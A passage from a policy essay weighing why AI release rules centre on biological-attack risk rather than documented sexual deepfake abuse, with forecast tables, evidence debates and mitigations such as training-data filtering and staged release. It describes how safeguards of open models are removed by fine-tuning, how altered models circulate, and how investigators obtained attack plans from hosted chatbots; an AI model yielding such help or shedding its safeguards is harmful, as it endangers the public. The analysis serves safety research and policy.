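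The search terms probably exaggerated the result. They favour research on telling real images from fake ones, and could miss a paper on protecting photographs from sexual editing. Choosing the most cited papers also favours older work. Qiwei and colleagues go too far in saying that NCII probably accounts for more than half of all generative AI use, because they rely on studies of Grok's public images and of deepfake videos. But none of the 39 papers addressed the most common use of deepfake video, so their main finding would hold even after substantial corrections.

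It is less clear that the victims' sex caused the neglect. Qiwei and colleagues discuss other obstacles, including a lack of institutional support, worries about getting published and reviewers' discomfort with sexual subjects. These could discourage research on male victims too. A proper test would compare the attention this abuse received with the attention given to an equally common and well-documented sexual harm to men. Qiwei and colleagues did not attempt one. The researchers who build deepfake detectors also have little say over whether a company releases a language model.

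Lawmakers have passed laws on CSAM and fake intimate images, so they have not ignored these victims. If there was bias, it probably affected which harms people saw as AI safety questions more than which harms they thought deserved a law.

Qiwei and colleagues ask the field to treat non-consensual intimate imagery as a core safety problem and to limit access to models and fine-tuning methods that can copy a person's likeness from a few photographs. In support, they cite Seger and colleagues' argument that some powerful models are too risky to publish. Image abuse, like the risk of biological attacks, can therefore be used to argue for withholding a model, although few people have used it that way.

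### Does talk of catastrophe crowd out present harms?

Several of these explanations rest on the idea that people have limited attention, and that focusing on possible catastrophes takes it away from harms that are already happening. A committee of Britain's House of Lords warned that exaggerated fears of human extinction must not distract policymakers from nearer dangers, including child sexual exploitation material, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. *Nature*'s editors made a similar plea in 2023, which *Big bang, low bar* disputes. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) say they take long-term risks seriously but argue that extreme visions of superintelligence weaken AI governance.

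In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this idea on the public in three online survey experiments, which ran between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. One group read five news headlines about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, each with a short introduction. A second group read about immediate harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in a single newspaper style so that differences in tone would not affect the results.

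Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the second and third experiments, they also rated how likely the outcomes were and how much they would matter. If worry about catastrophe reduces concern about immediate harms, participants who had read about human extinction should have rated those harms lower than the control group did.

In the first experiment, headlines about extinction raised ratings of AI's ability to cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale, and ratings of its ability to cause immediate harm by 0.18. In the third and largest experiment, the increases were 0.25 and 0.12, and the increase for immediate harm was no longer statistically significant after correction for the number of hypotheses tested.

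One result did suggest distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance after the same correction (P = 0.051). The third experiment, which had more participants, found a small difference in the opposite direction on the same question, which could easily have been chance. In every group, participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

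This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people care less about present harms, but it doesn't show what years of such coverage would do. The immediate harms that worried participants most were ethical problems, bias, misinformation and job losses, so the results are limited evidence about sexual images in particular. Most importantly, Hoes and Gilardi measured public concern, and legislators or companies' safety teams might divide their time quite differently. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) also notes that the experiments leave open the effects on institutional agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

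Public opinion can't explain the emphasis on catastrophe either. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports a test of messages about AI on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, and messages about existential risk had the least in every demographic group. If the people who wrote release rules had been following public opinion, the abuse of children would have been an obvious place to start.

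The laws are the best available evidence on policymakers, and legislatures were evidently able to deal with both image abuse and catastrophic risks. California passed its catastrophe law in the same year that Congress passed the Take It Down Act. Britain hosted an international summit on the extreme risks of AI in 2023 and has since banned CSAM generators. But these laws don't show whether the image laws would have come sooner if catastrophic risks had received less attention, or whether companies' safety teams, which are much smaller than governments, had to choose between the two problems.

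### Which explanations have the most support

Severity is the best-supported explanation because it is written into the rules' thresholds and also explains why they include hacking. The difference between text and images is the next best supported. It follows from what text-only models can do, but it fails for companies that make both text and image models.

| Rank | Explanation | What it explains best | Basis |
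|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Severity | Which harms the release rules cover | Stated in the rules |
| 2 | Text rather than images | Assessments of text-only models | Partly inference |
| 3 | Timing | The lack of effort to recall old image models | Stated by researchers; fails for video models |
| 4 | Funding and expertise | Why biology had well-prepared advocates | Funding documented; its effect is inference |
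| 5 | Legal barrier to testing | The lack of CSAM tests before release | Barrier documented; its effect on the rules is inference |
| 6 | Existing law | The preference for punishing users | Stated by some researchers; fails for NCII |
| 7 | Whose harm it was | Neglect of NCII in technical research | Neglect documented; the motive is inference |
| 8 | Hosted developers' interests | Some companies' support for restrictions | Mostly inference, with strong counterexamples |

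Funding and expertise may also help explain why severity became the test. The definition that Seger and colleagues cited in 2023 and the one OpenAI adopted in 2025 both include hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, so OpenAI may have taken the idea from the research that Open Philanthropy supported. The similar wording doesn't prove this, since people concerned with national security could have arrived at such a threshold on their own. Companies' internal records of how they drew up their policies would be better evidence than any public document, and could change the order of the lower half of the table.

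## Should documented abuse have counted for more?

Release rules for language models concentrate on biological attacks because such an attack could be so severe. Whether that severity also justifies leaving out image abuse depends on how many deaths an open release would likely cause, and on whether deaths are the only harm the rules should count.

### How many deaths could one release cause?

No large AI-assisted biological attack has happened, so any estimate of expected deaths has to use a probability based on people's judgement. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports the largest survey of experts on this question. In 2025 the institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 people with strong forecasting records how likely it was that people would cause an epidemic killing more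 than 100,000 in 2028. The median expert said 0.3%, but 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems.

On these figures, AI would add 1.2 percentage points to the annual chance of an epidemic. An epidemic that only just met the definition would kill 100,000 people, so the added risk amounts to 1,200 expected deaths a year. Deadlier epidemics would raise that total. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, assumes about 2.5 million deaths, and a pandemic like COVID-19 might kill 30 million.

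The risk described so far is from AI in general. A decision about one open model should count only the risk that model adds, and nobody has measured what share of the total that would be. The table shows the expected deaths a year if that share were 10%, 1% or 0.1%.

| Deaths in the epidemic | Added by AI in general | One release, 10% share | One release, 1% share | One release, 0.1% share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
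| 100,000 | 1,200 | 120 | 12 | 1 |
| 2.5 million | 30,000 | 3,000 | 300 | 30 |
| 30 million | 360,000 | 36,000 | 3,600 | 360 |

The results range from about one death a year to 36,000. A 10% share might be reasonable for the first open model to offer a dangerous ability long before any rival, and 0.1% for a model slightly better than several that are already public. The last row is extreme because it assumes that every such epidemic would be as deadly as COVID-19. Even low shares are a concern, because many small increases can add up.

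The survey question that came closest to measuring the share was about safeguards. The median expert put the yearly risk at 1.25% if AI had enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. The estimate fell to 0.4% if the most advanced models also had to stay closed and resist attempts to trick them, and companies selling synthetic DNA had to screen their customers and orders. By these estimates, the safeguards would remove about nine-tenths of the added risk. But that figure is for all the safeguards together, with every advanced model covered, so it doesn't show how much keeping one model closed would reduce the risk.

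The starting probabilities are doubtful too. Most of those surveyed expected AI to need until after 2030 to match the virologists, but the institute and SecureBio found that OpenAI's hosted model o3 had done so by April 2025. Taken literally, the experts' answers then implied a risk of 1.5% a year. But Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that 77 experts and forecasters, surveyed after o3 had passed the test, still gave a median of 0.3%. The middle half of their answers ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold difference.

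These forecasters also predicted the outcome of Active Site's laboratory trial. Their median forecast was that 27% of novices with language models would complete the core tasks, but only 5.2% did. The virologists' median forecast was 40%, the furthest from the result. After learning the result, the forecasters lowered their median estimate of the risk of an outbreak to 0.2%. That estimate covers every human cause, including laboratory accidents, so the part due to AI must be smaller. At 100,000 deaths per epidemic, AI could add at most 200 expected deaths a year, a sixth of the figure from the first survey. But the forecasters said they would raise their estimate to 0.7% if a future trial found that models made novices five times as likely to succeed.

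Righetti reached a higher figure by a different method, multiplying the number of people able to make a virus by the chance that they would try and the chance that an attempt would start an epidemic. The estimate covers only individuals and very small groups. Righetti assumes that AI enables another 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helps them plan an attack. Expected deaths then rise from 2,000 a year to 14,000, with a plausible range of 1,200 to 305,000. The median estimate from eleven experts and forecasters who reviewed the work was 8,000. Active Site's trial showed no sign that models from mid-2025 helped novices this much, so the estimate applies to a possible future model.

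These numbers are a good reason to test language models for biological risk before releasing them, but they don't help much in deciding whether to release a particular model, because a developer could choose defensible figures that make the expected deaths look either negligible or unacceptable.

### Comparing deaths with abuse

To add image abuse to the same table, analysts would have to decide how many victims equal one death. If each of the 1.2 million children in the estimate by UNICEF and its partners counted as a thousandth of a death, the total would be 1,200, the same as the first survey's lowest figure for AI and epidemics. If each counted as a hundred-thousandth, the total would be 12. Analysts would also have to estimate how many of the deepfakes of these children depended on a particular open model.

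There is no agreed unit for choosing between those weights. Health economists compare illnesses with deaths by estimating how much healthy life each takes away. This method could count a victim's depression or anxiety, but not the violation itself, which is wrong even if the victim never learns of the image.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) comes closer to a common scale by reporting how severe 272 experts judged a wide range of AI risks to be, with a maximum score of five. Capabilities that could cause mass harm averaged 3.49. These scores can rank risks, but multiplying them by numbers of victims would be meaningless, because a score of four does not mean twice as much harm as a score of two. They also reflect the opinions of experts, who may know little about what the abuse is like.

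Many people would object to the calculation even if a perfect unit existed. They would say that a child has a right not to be turned into sexual material, and that no one may trade this right for a slightly lower risk to other people. Taken to its limit, this view would also forbid cameras and ordinary photo editors, which offenders misuse too. Releasing a model is also different from abusing someone with it. The view is more persuasive as a demand that developers take reasonable precautions, even when another danger is expected to kill more people.

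Women and girls suffer most of the image abuse, while developers, researchers and businesses share the benefits of open release. An epidemic would threaten everyone, including the people who decide whether to release a model. Few of them are likely to be targeted with sexual deepfakes, so they have more personal reason to worry about an epidemic.

The best reply from people who put mass death first is that the victims of an epidemic have rights too. They would include many women and girls, and none of them would have agreed to the risk. The law can also offer some help to a victim of image abuse, but it can't help someone who has died. A company with a small safety team still has to decide what to test first, even if it refuses to compare the harms. In the middle row of the table, even a 1% share means 300 expected deaths a year from one release.

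This reply is a convincing reason to put biology first for a language model that may give real help with an attack, but not to leave out image abuse altogether. A release policy can cover several harms, as OpenAI's and Meta's already do, and checking an image generator's training data does not use virologists' time.

### How much proof to require

People who agree about the size of both harms can still disagree about how much proof a restriction needs. On one view, governments should restrict a release only when someone has shown that it adds risk. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) criticises this view and collects examples of it. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a California bill on advanced AI, he said the state's approach must rest on "empirical evidence and science". Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors argued in 2024 that policymakers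 should hold risks to a high standard of evidence before committing to strong measures. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that estimates of the risk from very advanced AI mean little without past cases to calibrate them.

The argument for waiting for evidence of harm before restricting models is that restrictions have definite drawbacks, while people can imagine a catastrophe from almost any technology. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) notes that media reports about AI and biology, often featuring the heads of think tanks and AI companies, had already influenced policy. The experiments available then had found no statistically significant effect.

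Those who argue from the stakes reply that the first proof could be the catastrophe. Casper and colleagues give the example of the space shuttle Challenger, whose nine successful launches helped lead engineers to neglect safety warnings before it exploded in 1986. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, call the tendency to infer future risks only from past experience the "Lucretius problem". Open models pose a further difficulty because nobody can reverse their release. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, lists the release of catastrophically dangerous models among the events that could leave governments unable to restrain AI later, and argues that governments should be cautious because they may not recognise the point of no return.

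If only a recorded attack counted as evidence, no study could justify acting before an attack happened. But high stakes alone, with no test of plausibility, could justify withholding every new model. Carpenter and colleagues propose that analysts systematically generate and refine catastrophic scenarios before assigning probabilities, which at least exposes the assumptions to criticism, though it cannot supply the missing data.

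For image models, the argument from evidence favours giving abuse more weight, because the NTIA and Kapoor et al. both found that open models had made abuse worse. This matters most for new kinds of image model, which developers can still withhold.

The same standard does not yet justify restricting language models on biological grounds, because the studies of novices do not show that an open release would lead to an attack.

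If stakes are measured in deaths, the argument from stakes gives feared biological attacks more weight than documented image abuse. On that view, a developer should hold back a language model that might help cause an epidemic, even without proof that it would, and can leave image abuse to the criminal law. However, much of the argument's force comes from irreversibility, and abusive images, like released models, cannot be recalled. Anyone who worries about irreversible harm as well as mass death therefore has a reason to be cautious about image models too.

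Companies and states adopted the argument from stakes in their policies and laws on language models, while NTIA accepted the evidence on image models and still advised against restricting release. The risk of biological weapons therefore affected release without meeting the standard of evidence, even though image abuse could meet that standard and have no effect. The greater severity of biological attacks explains much of this difference, but not why evidence of abuse counted for so little in decisions about the models that caused it.

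Casper and colleagues suggest a way to act before the debate is settled. They distinguish rules that limit what developers may do from rules about how they do it, such as duties to register models, assess risks and report incidents. Poor evidence can justify delaying a ban but not a reporting duty, because the reports would supply the evidence. In response to the objection that this would burden companies, they say the largest developers have already promised to do many of these things.

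Reporting duties would suit image models especially well. Even requiring developers to say whether they had tested their safeguards against fine-tuning would improve on what Kamachee and colleagues found among developers of open video models. But Casper and colleagues also defend rules that apply only above a cost or computing threshold. Image generators are small enough to escape many such rules, which would then produce no evidence on the harm that is easiest to document. Legislators could avoid this by also covering any widely used model that makes realistic images of people.

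### Image abuse as a warning about language models

Image abuse could also have counted for more as a precedent. In *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, a talk to AI safety researchers, Casper (2025) described non-consensual sexual deepfakes as one of the first areas where AI was having widespread and devastating effects, and argued that anyone who takes AI safety seriously must take the risks of open-weight models seriously. Casper and Max Kamachee, who worked together on the study of video deepfakes, also helped write the Belfer Center's October 2026 paper on AI-enabled terrorism. At least some researchers therefore see the two problems as closely connected.

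Open image and language models are most alike in that users can remove their safeguards. A would-be attacker does not need the skill to remove them, because other people have already shared thousands of altered language models. Most people who make sexual fakes likewise use tools that someone else built. Language models, like image models, cannot be recalled once they have spread.

A third, less certain similarity is that a few models may account for most of the harm. Kamachee and colleagues found this to be true of image models. If it were also true in biology, rules for a few of the strongest open models could remove most of the danger with little burden on everyone else. But people kept using the same versions of Stable Diffusion for years, whereas Casper noted that a powerful new open-weight language model was appearing every few weeks. Regulators would have to keep reassessing which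 models the rules should cover.

In an interview for Pazzanese (2026), *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, Casper explained the Belfer Center paper's prediction that a very large AI-enabled terrorist attack will probably involve either an open-weight model or a closed one with poor safeguards. Those two categories cover almost every model except well-protected hosted ones, so the prediction could prove right without showing that open release was to blame. The paper takes its thresholds for a major attack from laws on advanced AI, which exclude image abuse, so the paper excludes it too.

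The differences between the harms matter more for predicting an attack. A virus attack takes difficult physical work, and far fewer people want to carry one out than want to make fake sexual images. Righetti estimated that about three in ten million biologists with doctorates and laboratory training would try to make a virus for an attack in a given year, and a smaller share of other people. In Umbach and colleagues' ten-country survey, 1.8% of adults admitted making, sharing or threatening to share fake sexual images.

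Righetti's figures imply that, even with much more helpful AI, there would be only about one attempted attack every 20 years by people capable of making a virus. At that rate, there would be about an 85% chance of no attempts in any three years. The abuse of Stable Diffusion became obvious within weeks because so many people wanted sexual images. A dangerous language model could be public for years before an attack happened, so the lack of one is weak evidence of whether releasing the model was safe.

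The desire to kill is not always so rare. *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026) describes interviews with former members of Boko Haram, who said the group had begun using AI years earlier. Juelich, who also co-wrote the Belfer Center paper, cites a November 2026 report by the US Government Accountability Office, whose investigators obtained viable plans for terrorist attacks from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. The plans included bombings and strikes on the electrical grid. But a group that wants to carry out such attacks may not want to start an epidemic, which could kill its own supporters. All four chatbots are also hosted, and each failure of a hosted model's safeguards reduces the added risk of an open one.

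Abuse of open image models is therefore strong evidence about what happens to an open model's safeguards, but weak evidence about how many people will try to misuse a language model for biology. It gives people who already think a model could help cause an epidemic a reason not to rely on refusals. It should do little to persuade people who doubt that the model could help.

### Measures that would reduce both harms

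If the same measures reduce both harms, companies and legislators can avoid much of the dispute over which matters more. The most promising measure for language models is to filter the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary text and others on text without documents that might teach knowledge relevant to biological threats. The strictest filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a list, about 8% of the main training text. A less strict version used a second program to keep some of the harmless documents. Filtering added less than 1% to the computing power needed for training.

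The researchers then gave the models multiple-choice questions on related but harmless biology. On the original test, always choosing the longest answer scored 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing, so they used versions that were harder to guess. On the most demanding version, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not drop.

More importantly for open release, the effect survived fine-tuning. The researchers trained the filtered models further on the kind of text they had removed, using about 300 million tokens (pieces of words). The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training, more than ten times as many as models with earlier safeguards. Ordinary fine-tuning on harmless text did not restore the missing knowledge either.

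These models were far smaller and weaker than the leading open ones, and larger models may infer more from the text that remains. Multiple-choice questions do not measure whether a model can guide someone through laboratory work. The fine-tuning took only about 17 hours on two advanced chips, so a well-funded group could do much more.

The filtered models also performed well when the researchers supplied a passage containing the answer, even though they had never learned the information. Adding a second safeguard, which disrupts a model's processing of harmful topics, helped, but no combination of safeguards withstood both fine-tuning and supplied text. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the model adds little when text is supplied, because a person who can find the text could read it without help. Zhang and colleagues' results for novices count against this.

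Filtering training data is less promising for images than for biology. Specialised biology is a small part of what a language model needs to learn, but a general image model can hardly do without pictures of children or of adult bodies. In Creţu and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning undid most of the benefit of filtering, and most users avoided the filtered Stable Diffusion 2.0. A developer of a model that handles both text and images could apply both filters before training, but should expect the biology filter to protect better.

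Staged release could help with both harms by giving testers time to find problems while the developer can still withdraw the model. Özcan and colleagues propose tiers of access that depend on demonstrated safety and each model's particular risks. Testers could check whether fine-tuning a language model restores dangerous knowledge. They could also check how easily someone can adapt an image model to make sexual fakes of a real person, using only adults who have consented to the test. Casper also described a compromise in which a developer publishes some of a model's layers and keeps the rest on its own servers, though researchers have not yet made this secure and efficient.

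The third shared measure could require sites that distribute models to remove add-on files for making sexual images of real people, and language models altered to give dangerous biological help. Sites would have to judge the language models carefully, because safety researchers also use models that don't refuse requests. Removal would probably do more against image abuse, which involves many casual users, than against biological attacks, because a single determined attacker needs only one remaining copy.
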